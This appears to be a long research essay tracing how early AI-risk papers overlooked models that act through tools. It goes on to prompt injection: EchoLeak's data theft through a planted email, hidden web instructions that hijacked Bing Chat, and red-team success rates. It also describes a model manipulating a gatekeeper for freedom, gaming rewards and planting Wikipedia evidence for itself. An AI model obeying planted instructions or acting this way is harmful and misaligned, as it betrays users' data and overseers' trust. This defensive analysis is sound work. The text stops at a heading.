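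The short post *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner who asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. The most useful resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let it carry out the work. The owner would then have to reject that plan to keep the AI a tool.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, made a more practical version of this argument in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argued that AI systems confined to tasks like prediction and classification, with people approving and carrying out every action, would be less intelligent, less efficient and worth less money than systems that act on their own. If that is right, the safety of text-only systems hardly matters, because businesses will not keep them text-only. In 2021 the argument seemed only half right, since the most impressive language systems had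 come from plain prediction. The commercial part has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an undated page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about AI risk, gives much the same explanation for the later turn to agents: they make business sense and users want them.

### Kenton and colleagues, March 2021

Most alignment research in these years nevertheless assumed a system that acts, often a physical one. According to Kenton and colleagues, the influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, focused on autonomous agents with direct control over the world, such as a cleaning robot, and claimed that recommendation and speech systems had relatively little potential to cause harm. Kenton and colleagues disputed this by arguing that text alone could do serious harm. They put much less weight on the possibility that language models would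 soon be able to do more than produce text.

"Alignment of Language Agents" uses the term "language agents" for both GPT-3 and systems that learn by trial and error to play text-based games. It does not discuss one difference between them. In a text-based game, a player types "open door" and the door opens, so the text is an action, though only inside the game. Text sent to a restaurant booking tool is also an action, but it reserves a real table.

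Kenton and colleagues distinguish language agents, which act through text communication with a human, from "delegate agents", which take physical actions in the real world. A program that books a table online fits neither description. They acknowledge that the line between the two is fuzzy, but mention only physical actuators, such as motors and switches, although connecting a model to another company's software is far cheaper than building it a robot body.

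"Alignment of Language Agents" gives several reasons for putting language agents first. Progress on language had been fast, a system that can only write seemed easier to control than one that can act, and it might be able to explain itself in words. The paper also points out that companies can deploy digital technology faster than physical products, which is correct but applies equally to digital actions and digital text.

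The paper covers unintended harms caused by mistakes of the system's designers. Kenton and colleagues explicitly leave malicious use, job losses and misplaced trust to others. Several of these topics reappeared in DeepMind's December taxonomy, which Kenton, Weidinger, Gabriel and Irving also helped write. One mistake the paper does cover is failing to consider situations that differ from those in training. A web page with instructions planted for the model would be such a situation. The paper's example for language models is milder. When asked which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, GPT-3 gave an equally nonsensical answer.

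#### Deception and manipulation without intent

The most careful part of the paper is its treatment of deception. Kenton and colleagues wanted a definition that did not depend on whether a system has beliefs or intentions, so they adapted one from research on animal signals. A system deceives a person if three conditions hold:

1. The person registers some signal from the system, which can include the absence of a signal.
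2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system and that would be appropriate if the signal meant that X was true.
3. X is not true.

"Benefit" here means a better score on whatever the system was trained to achieve, or on a goal that researchers infer from its behavior in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the booking assistant's last message is "You're all set for Friday", although the table is for Saturday, and the user clicks a thumbs-up. If developers trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, the message meets all three conditions. If the user's response doesn't advance the model's objective, the message is merely an error. This distinction is useful because developers may be able to remove a reward for misleading people even if they cannot eliminate every mistake. The definition also avoids the problem that worried Bender and colleagues, because researchers can use it to identify deception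 without attributing a mind to the system.

Manipulation has a similar definition. A person again responds in a way that benefits the system, this time because the system has bypassed their rational deliberation, put them in a faulty state of mind or pressured them by imposing a penalty for refusing. Guilt-tripping and flattery can qualify. The authors admit that the definition is broad enough to include a joke or a plot twist, and say they would rather know about too many cases than too few.

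In these definitions, the system has an objective and may pursue it in ways its designers never wanted, which is a large part of what people mean by agency. But it affects the world only through people who read its words. In the booking example, the definition of deception covers the false confirmation at the end, but neither definition covers the £80 payment a few steps earlier, because the payment involves no signal to any human.

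Kenton and colleagues do discuss systems that game an objective without deceiving anyone. In one example, a model trained to summarise text using a learned estimate of what people would like eventually wrote summaries that scored highly on the estimate but poorly with people. In another, a system in a simulated boat race learned to go round in circles because doing so earned reward. They note that most known examples come from delegate agents like the boat, and that evidence from language agents was only beginning to appear. Gaming an objective needs no human victim, so this idea applies to an agent with tools more easily than their account of manipulation does.

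#### The gatekeeper

Only one passage in Kenton and colleagues' paper describes a language model gaining the ability to act. Drawing on earlier work by Yudkowsky and on *Thinking inside the box*, they imagine a language agent that manipulates a human gatekeeper into giving it more freedom, for example by letting it interact freely with the internet or giving it physical actuators. They recognise that these connections would change what a text-only system could do. Manipulating the gatekeeper is one of the two forms of manipulation that worry them most, along with manipulating people into giving the system better feedback.

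In their scenario, the system persuades someone to let it out. In practice, developers later connected models to browsers and other software because this made the products more useful, and no model had to persuade them. A defence against manipulation, such as having a second person judge the system's messages, does not stop a company from deliberately making that connection. Branwen's essay better explains how text-only systems would stop being text-only, although it covers less of what such a system could do to the people it talks to.

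Kenton and colleagues also come close to recommending outside access. They consider debate as one remedy for deception, in which two systems argue and a human picks the winner. They write that a system may need to be able to retrieve information and cite evidence to refute a lie, which could expose it to hostile text in the same way as WebGPT.

### What the two groups took from each other

The two groups read each other's work. Kenton and colleagues describe their paper as complementary to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and Solaiman and Dennison cite Kenton and colleagues on harmful content. They mostly drew on each other's ideas about text, the subject they had in common. Anyone who followed the alignment citations could have found the idea of a system that pursues an objective by unexpected means, but that idea did not shape Solaiman and Dennison's choice of topics or tests.

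Two broader documents from the second half of 2021 covered more of what was missing. In August, Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which uses "foundation model" to mean a large model that can be adapted to many tasks. Section 4.9, on safety and alignment, covers misspecified goals and the difficulty of predicting what such a model will be able to do. The section on misuse is more conventional and largely covers content such as disinformation, fake images and harassment, which Bommasani and colleagues expected to become cheaper to produce and easier to tailor to a victim.

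In September, Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They treated resistance to hostile inputs as a main problem alongside alignment, and they discussed how machine learning could make cyberattacks more powerful and easier to carry out, and how it could help defenders. Both topics are close to gaps in DeepMind's list. But they were writing an agenda for researchers across machine learning, so they organized the paper by research problem rather than listing harms that someone could check a language model against.

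## Systems that already searched, remembered and wrote code in 2021

In July 2021, around the time DeepMind's researchers were finishing their list of risks, OpenAI and Facebook both published work on language models whose output went to other software as well as to readers. OpenAI's Codex wrote programs, and OpenAI ran them to see whether they worked. Facebook's BlenderBot 2.0 searched the internet and kept notes on the people it talked to. In December, OpenAI published WebGPT, which could browse the web. The researchers who built them also wrote about the dangers of these systems, so their papers show which harms people could already foresee.

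### Codex

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A related version powered the coding assistant Copilot. They tested Codex on 164 small programming problems they had written, each with unit tests, short programs that check whether a solution behaves correctly. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each, Codex produced at least one working solution for 70.2% of the problems.

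Researchers had usually scored such models by comparing the text of a program with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found this unreliable, because programs that did the wrong thing often resembled the reference more closely than programs that worked. They had to run the code to check it, which they recognised was a security risk. They therefore built a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop a program from altering the host computer, remaining on it, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. A firewall blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed. Chen and colleagues were thus already working to limit what a model's output could reach five months before DeepMind published its list.

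The paper also contains a hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering for identifying factors that could lead to harm. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) later set out the approach in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, which covers technical, social, political and economic hazards.

One of the main hazards was over-reliance. Codex could suggest code that looked right but did not do what the user wanted, and novices were especially likely to accept it. Chen and colleagues expected over-reliance to become harder to prevent as models improved, since people check a tool less when it is usually right. They also found that Codex often chose clearly insecure settings when asked to create encryption keys.

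Another hazard was misalignment. Chen and colleagues tested for it by putting three solved examples before each problem, either correct or containing subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, even when the prompt told it to write correct code, and the gap grew with model size. They concluded that Codex was continuing the pattern in the prompt when it could have done better. They warned that a much more capable model, trained on users' approval, might write harmful code that looked good even on careful inspection.

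The Codex team also tested malicious uses. Codex struggled to write code that injects commands into a database, but easily wrote code that encrypts every file in a folder, which is one component of ransomware. It never beat even basic scanning tools at finding security flaws. The team also monitored online forums and found no mention of anyone using language models to develop malware. They judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, but expected that more powerful models might.

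Two of their warnings involve attackers. Attackers might plant code in public repositories so that a model trained on it would make dangerous suggestions. They also publish malicious software packages under misspelled versions of popular names, and Codex would complete such a misspelling if the user began typing it. In both cases, the model gets the bad material from its training data or from the user's own mistake. The experiment with buggy examples had shown that text in the context window could make Codex's output worse, but Chen and colleagues did not ask what would happen if an attacker put such text there.

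"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the 2021 paper on Codex, relied mainly on human review for safety. "Qualified operators" were to check the code before running or trusting it, unless other precautions were in place. Interface design, monitoring and limits on use would also help. The paper did not analyse a product that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, although its own test procedure already generated programs and ran them in a sandbox without a reviewer.

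### BlenderBot 2.0

Facebook released its chatbot on 16 July 2021 with the complete model and code. According to Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), it was the first chatbot that could both search the internet and build up a long-term memory. It worked in four steps:

1. One model read the conversation and wrote a search query.
2. A program sent the query to a search engine and collected the top few pages.
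3. A second model read those pages along with the conversation and wrote the reply.
4. Another component wrote a short note of anything worth remembering, for use in conversations days or months later.

The search in step 2 is tool use, and the notes in step 4 are persistent memory. Both improved conversation. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) had crowdworkers chat with a version that searched and one that did not. The crowdworkers marked 5.3% of the searching version's replies as factually incorrect, compared with 7.1% for the other. In *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (2021), one version with stored summaries brought up the other person's topics from earlier sessions in 33.8% of its replies, compared with 14.5% for the original BlenderBot.

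Facebook's announcement acknowledged that the internet and long-term memory brought "new safety challenges", but did not name any. The two papers were more specific. Komeili and colleagues warned that websites might contain toxic, biased or false material. They suggested filtering out toxic material much as developers filter training data, and left fact-checking to a separate field of research. They also considered the search engine a safety advantage, because search companies had spent decades dealing with bad pages. "We rely on Bing to provide high quality search results," Shuster told the technology site Engadget (*Facebook's BlenderBot chat AI no longer has the mental capacity of a goldfish*).

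This made sense for false or offensive pages. But search engines rank pages for human readers, while BlenderBot received them as plain text, often including the headers and sidebars, as *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023) describes. Komeili and colleagues did not consider whether their model would ignore a strange line in a sidebar, as a person can, or whether someone might write such a line for the model to read.

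*Beyond Goldfish Memory* treats stored notes as a privacy question. It points out that people may reveal personal interests, and explains that the memory stays private to each individual's conversation. Separate stores prevent one user's secrets from reaching another, but they don't address a false note in a user's own store, which is the problem the 2023 study took up.

Komeili and colleagues also wrote that machine learning would eventually need methods that "interact with the world", and they suggested goal-directed tasks as a use for internet access. They discussed no harms from that step and warned only about what the chatbot might read and repeat.

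### A forecast with shopping assistants

Three weeks later, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described the next five years of AI as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, started with the events of 2022 and wrote each following year through 2026 by treating the earlier events as given.

In the story's 2022, people dream of an assistant that can respond to "Buy me a USB stick" by searching, comparing prices and reviews, and making the purchase, and of another that can build a personal website from the user's files. Developers would assemble these assistants from many calls to a language model, each handling part of the job. In 2023, most of the new apps don't work. In 2024, the models still "aren't really that agentic", and when they write notes to themselves over many steps, they tend to end up writing gibberish. By 2026 the assistants work,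 and people ask them to order toothpaste and an air purifier.

This is a good description of agents with tools, and Kokotajlo published it four months before DeepMind's list. Yet almost all the harm in the story comes from text. Governments and campaigns train models to spread propaganda, social networks nudge users towards approved opinions, and the internet splits into territories with different censorship. No assistant buys the wrong product, falls for a fake shop or leaks files it was using for a task. The closest thing to an accident is a chatbot that drags out conversations because it was rewarded for longer ones, which its developers quickly correct.

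Kokotajlo also had a much larger harm in mind. In a later comment under *What 2026 looks like*, he explained that AI systems took over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he stopped because he found this difficult to write about. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a later co-author of his, who is not a neutral judge, found the forecast largely right but noted that a predicted rise in AI propaganda had not happened. Even so, the forecast did better on what models would be able to do than on the harm it described in most detail.

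### WebGPT

*WebGPT* appeared in December 2021, months after DeepMind's researchers had finished their work, so they could not have taken it into account. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) connected GPT-3 to a browser that showed web pages as plain text, so that it would write paragraph-length answers to questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and support them with quotations from the web.

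At each step, a program gave the model a written summary that included the question and the text of the current page. The model replied with a command to send a query to Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, save a quotation or stop browsing. The program carried out the command and called the model again with a fresh summary, which was the model's only record of its earlier actions. The program ignored anything else the model wrote but counted it towards the limit on actions. Once the browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the quotations it had saved.

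WebGPT was therefore an agent even by the stricter definition in Anthropic's guide, whereas BlenderBot, with its fixed order of steps, was a workflow.

#### Training on human preferences

GPT-3 did not know the browser's commands, so people demonstrated them. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of someone answering a question with the browser, and trained the model to imitate them. They also showed people pairs of answers, about 21,500 pairs in all, and asked which was better. From these judgements they trained a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

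P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and a lead of one point raises it to about 73%.

The researchers used these scores in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that behaviour leading to high scores becomes more likely. The score came at the end of each attempt, with a penalty for differing too much from the model trained on the demonstrations. The second was to generate up to 64 answers and keep the one with the highest score, which needs no further training.

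The best system combined imitation with this selection among 64 answers, without reinforcement learning, which added little on top of selection. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The answers looked more authoritative than GPT-3's because they had citations, and Nakano and colleagues worried that people would trust them too much.

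#### Risks of live web access

Section 6.5 of the WebGPT paper discusses live web access in three paragraphs. Nakano and colleagues point out that the model has this access during both training and use, and that it could create risks for the user and for other people. For example, a model that can fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer.

A model could learn to add evidence for its own answers to web pages without anyone asking for this or demonstrating it. Suppose that, during training, the model happens to add a supporting sentence to an article and then quotes that sentence. The answer now seems better supported, so the reward model gives it a higher score. Nakano and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning would "likely" strengthen the behaviour if the model ever stumbled on it.

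The WebGPT paper judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low. The browser only let the model send searches to Bing and follow existing links, so it had no direct way to edit anything. The paper cited the 2016 science fiction novel *Crystal Society* for the possibility that a sufficiently capable system might find a way around these limits, but judged WebGPT far from capable enough. For the more serious risks of much more capable models, it cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

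Nakano and colleagues concluded that the more capable a model is, the stronger the evidence of safety developers should have before giving it web access, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests for early detection of a model exploiting its situation.

Hardly anything in the 2021 taxonomies resembles this example. The edit damages Wikipedia as soon as the model submits the form, whether or not the user believes the answer. The harm comes from the model's permission to edit, and the obvious remedy is to withhold that permission. DeepMind's category of misinformation would cover the false sentence but not the model's act of adding it to Wikipedia. Nakano and colleagues also noticed that the harm could occur before the system had any users, which is true of many kinds of agent.

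The WebGPT paper did not consider the opposite danger, that a web page might contain instructions that change what the model does. It reported that WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources and that training encouraged the model to pick references that raters would find convincing, but it treated a bad page only as weak evidence. The short list of commands would have limited the damage in any case. A hostile page might have spoiled an answer or sent WebGPT to another site, but it could not have made the model spend anyone's money.

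### Five explanations

#### The technology of the day

The simplest explanation for the focus on text is that language models couldn't do much else. In tests, Codex struggled with small pieces of malicious code, so it could not have carried out a whole cyber attack. OpenAI had also looked for signs of such use and found none. Even Kokotajlo, who expected rapid progress, predicted that assistants would not work reliably until 2026. This evidence supports DeepMind's decision to leave out risks that seemed several years away.

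But the limits of the technology do not fully explain why the taxonomies treated language models as text generators. WebGPT could not fill in forms either, yet in section 6.5 of their paper, Nakano and colleagues worked out what their training method would lead it to do with one more permission. Other researchers had also trained systems to operate web browsers by 2017 and 2018, as the WebGPT paper notes, though not with large language models.

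This test is a little unfair to DeepMind's researchers. People who have just built a browser for a model have an obvious reason to think about what it might do there, and Codex and BlenderBot 2.0 came out when the taxonomy was nearly finished. The shorter version of the taxonomy, published in June 2022, came late enough to consider these systems, but it mentioned WebGPT only as a way to make answers more factual. Building such a system did not always make its risks obvious either. Facebook's researchers had a model that searched and remembered, and the only dangers they named were bad content and loss of privacy.

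#### The demand for observed evidence

DeepMind's list labels ten of its 21 risks "anticipated", so a lack of observed cases is a poor explanation for what the taxonomies left out. OpenAI's researchers also discussed harms that nobody had yet seen. Chen and colleagues considered malware that keeps rewriting itself to avoid detection, although they had found nobody using language models for malware. OpenAI's researchers also raised the possibility of a model editing Wikipedia to support its own claims, though no one had caught a model doing this.

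A weaker and more convincing version is that DeepMind's researchers checked their list against published work, and a well-supported entry is harder to write when a harm has almost no literature. Nakano and colleagues, for example, had to cite a novel. The lack of literature could explain a short or tentative entry on tools, but not the absence of one.

#### The ease of measuring text

Text is easy to sample and score, but testing actions safely requires building an environment first, as OpenAI did for Codex with its sandbox and firewall. Even when systems acted, researchers mostly measured the text the systems produced. People compared WebGPT's finished answers, and only their overall ratings were used in training. Crowdworkers judged whether BlenderBot was engaging, consistent and knowledgeable. These ratings would not have revealed damage done during a search if the reply was good.

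This helps explain which risks DeepMind could label "observed", but it does less to explain which risks DeepMind listed. The list included job losses and a decline in creative work, which nobody can measure by sampling a model's output.

#### The division of labour with long-term safety research

On this explanation, the taxonomies excluded systems that act, leaving them to people who studied the distant future. There is good evidence for this. The 2022 version of DeepMind's taxonomy refers readers to other work for longer-term concerns, and Kenton and colleagues left malicious use to others. Nakano and colleagues cited *Superintelligence* when discussing serious risks from web access.

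The long-term researchers were not studying everyday accidents either. Kokotajlo's story has assistants that shop, but its harms are propaganda and, in the unwritten chapter, a takeover. An everyday accident, such as an assistant paying a deposit for the wrong night, was too speculative for a list of present harms and too minor for a forecast about humanity's future.

The two fields shared some researchers, and the Codex hazard analysis covers bias, security, jobs and alignment together. Researchers seem to have moved between the fields more easily than topics did, and neither field seems to have treated ordinary accidents with tools as part of its subject.

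#### The framing itself

The remaining explanation is that thinking of a model as a producer of text made other harms hard to see. Kenton and colleagues called language models agents throughout their paper but had no entry for a model that uses ordinary software badly, so the omission was evidently not just a matter of vocabulary.

However, Kenton and colleagues used the word "agent" while restricting their paper to text, so it is stronger evidence against vocabulary as the explanation than against framing. BlenderBot offers better evidence that framing mattered. Its developers described web search as a source of knowledge and saw a risk of bad knowledge. They described memory as personal information and saw a risk to privacy. The Codex paper similarly framed generated code in two different ways. When OpenAI ran the generated programs itself, it treated them as untrusted software that might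 attack the computer. When discussing the law, it compared generated code to auto-complete, reasoning that the user "retains complete control over editing and acceptance".

None of these authors explained why they left a particular harm out, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork. They probably omitted large attacks and long unattended tasks mostly because of the limits of the technology. Those limits explain much less of why they omitted hostile web pages and false memories, since a chatbot that anyone could download was already reading web pages and storing notes in July 2021. The framing and the division of labour are more likely reasons for those omissions.

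The WebGPT team had a model with a browser and asked, as alignment researchers often do, how a system might raise its score in a way nobody intended. Kenton and colleagues asked the same question but had no browsing model to apply it to. Facebook's researchers, who had a model with a search engine, did not ask it in their papers. Three cases are too few to prove much, and even the WebGPT team missed the danger of hostile pages. Seeing that danger requires treating every input as something an attacker may have written, as people in computer security do. Chen and colleagues took this approach to Codex's training data and the programs it wrote, but not to text that a stranger might get into its prompt.

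## Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when a language model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. It is direct if the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect if the text arrives in something the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email. DeepMind's list omits the indirect form, although BlenderBot 2.0 was already exposed to it in July 2021.

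### Instructions and data in one window

Suppose a user asks an assistant which of three restaurants would suit a quiet dinner. One restaurant's web page ends with a request that AI assistants finish their reply with a rhyme about soup.

1. The developer's program puts its standing instructions into the context window: help the user, be brief, use the pages below.
2. The program adds the user's question.
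3. It fetches the three web pages and adds their text, including the line about soup.
4. The model predicts the next word from everything in the window. It has learned in training that a reply usually does what a request asks, and the window now holds requests from the developer, the user and the restaurant.
5. The user gets a sensible comparison of the restaurants, followed by four lines about soup.

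A well-trained model will often ignore the line about soup, but nothing in its design guarantees this. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model has no separate channels for instructions and data, "only ever 'next token'". A token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers can label the web pages as outside material and train the model to give such material less weight. Both measures help, but the label is just one more input to the model's prediction, which can still be wrong.

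Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack that programmers can reliably prevent. Nobody has found an equivalent defense for language models. In SQL injection, something a visitor types into a web form, such as a surname, runs as a command to the database behind the website. Programmers prevent this by sending the database a command with a gap for the surname and sending the surname separately. The database never runs whatever fills the gap.

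### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for a closely related problem decades before language models could read web pages. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its customers could use a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run, and they could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

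One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost the billing information. The compiler was a deputy that, in Hardy's words, "serves two masters". It acted with authority from both the user and the company, and it had no way to keep the two apart.

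The compiler's code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, and "became wrong" only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. Something similar happens when a developer connects a language model to tools. In a summarising program, a model that follows a stray instruction writes a bad summary. The same weakness can cost money if a developer gives the unchanged model a bank card.

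Hardy proposed that whoever names a file also hand over permission to write to it, with the name and permission combined in a single object called a capability. The user at Tymshare could not have done this for a file they had no permission to write to. David C thinks language models are harder to repair than the compiler, and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. A programmer could rewrite the compiler to specify whose authority it was using at each step, but a language model's output does not reliably show whose request it is fulfilling.

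### Private reports, a name and the indirect form

On 3 May 2022, the company Preamble privately told OpenAI that text in the material GPT-3 was processing could override its instructions. OpenAI acknowledged the message within half an hour, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the same order of events and credits the report to Jon Cefalu. The report was confidential when DeepMind published the shorter version of its taxonomy the following month, so that paper can't be faulted for omitting it.

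The public learned of the problem on 11 September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction, and it followed the instruction instead, even when the prompt warned that the sentence might contain a trick. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He pointed out that companies were building products by joining their own instructions to text from users, the same practice that had made software vulnerable to SQL injection.

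Within days, Twitter users hijacked a GPT-3 bot that a recruitment startup had built to reply to tweets about remote work. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* records that they could make it post anything they liked. Willison quotes one reply, a threat to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

Willison at first hoped that separate inputs for instructions and data would fix prompt injection, as they had fixed SQL injection. A reader told him one OpenAI model already had separate inputs and was still vulnerable. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current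 design of language models.

In these early cases, the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who instead left instructions where the model would find them. They built a mock assistant that could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. All its tools returned content the researchers had prepared, so no real system was at risk. In one test, an email containing instructions led the assistant to forward them to everyone in the address book, so other people's assistants could read them too. In another, the instructions remained in the assistant's notes after a reset.

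They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding text in a page open in their own browser. In one session, a researcher played a journalist and asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the journalist's work and whether they wrote under their real name. The hidden text contained an instruction to obtain the name without raising suspicion, but did not specify how. Bing Chat also followed hidden instructions of a kind that would have ended the session if a user had typed them. Microsoft's filters still deleted clearly forbidden answers partway through, but Bing Chat kept following the instructions.

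Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. An attack on GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, was much less effective in larger programs. Their work is still a useful comparison with DeepMind's list because they started from the categories security specialists already used for attacks on ordinary software, such as data theft, fraud, intrusion and loss of service. They then asked how a hidden instruction could cause each one.

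### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, and it can read the emails and files its user can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which an email to an employee contained instructions for Copilot that looked like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could bring the email into its context window along with internal documents. The instructions led it to include private details from the window in a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer then contacted that address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything, and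 Copilot's answer did not mention the email.

The data at risk included emails, internal files and chats. There is no sign that anyone used the flaw against a real company. Microsoft said it had dealt with the problem before it affected customers, according to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). In the public record of the flaw, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency lists exploitation as "none". Victims would have had little chance of noticing such a leak, so this reassurance presumably depends a good deal on what Microsoft could see on its own servers. The record also lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

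The repair took five months, which Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman was very slow for a flaw like this. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair on its servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until 11 June to publish. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes strip some links and images from incoming outside material and reportedly let companies restrict Copilot's use of external communications. These changes make it harder for data to leave, but agents still handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", which Gruss identified as the cause of the flaw.

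EchoLeak was new because it needed no click from the victim. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to extract data from a real AI product, but this overstates its novelty somewhat. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which researchers discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed in July. That attack also began with an email and gathered data from the victim's inbox, but the victim had to click a link. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that people had already seen in a dozen products.

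### How often attacks succeed

In the largest public test, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), their account of the competition, describes 44 scenarios with simulated tools and 22 models whose names the organisers hid. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every type of scenario.

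Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. More capable models were not reliably safer. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so the comparison between direct and indirect attacks was not controlled, but the large difference suggests that testers who only type hostile messages into a chat will miss most of the problem.

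A second competition dealt only with indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no trace in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and a successful attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and present a normal-looking summary that omits it.

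Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable with the 2025 figure of 27.1%, because they are per attempt, while the 2025 figure is per session, and a session could contain many attempts. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less but could adapt an attack over several turns, which the rules did not allow.

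The number of attempts matters because an attacker can simply try again. If each attempt succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts a success rate of 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attempts are evidently not independent, and the defence seems to hold in some scenarios however often an attacker tries. Still, a defence that failed about once in 20 single attempts failed in most cases when the attacker had a hundred.

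Developers' own figures from 2026 are better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark it built with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. TechFeed describes the benchmark as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes competitors' rates within 15 attempts as 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

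Anthropic helped build this test and reported that its own model did best, so an independent check would be useful. The results also depend heavily on the test, since OpenAI's tests ranked the same family of models in the opposite order. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was therefore the most robust of the three in OpenAI's tests, but it was the weakest on Anthropic's benchmark, at 43.9% within 15 attempts. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time in OpenAI's tests, so direct attacks were again much less successful than indirect ones.

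Results also vary with what the model is operating. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases, even with safeguards on. A single score for a model is therefore weak evidence of how well a particular product resists prompt injection.

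### Whether anyone can solve it

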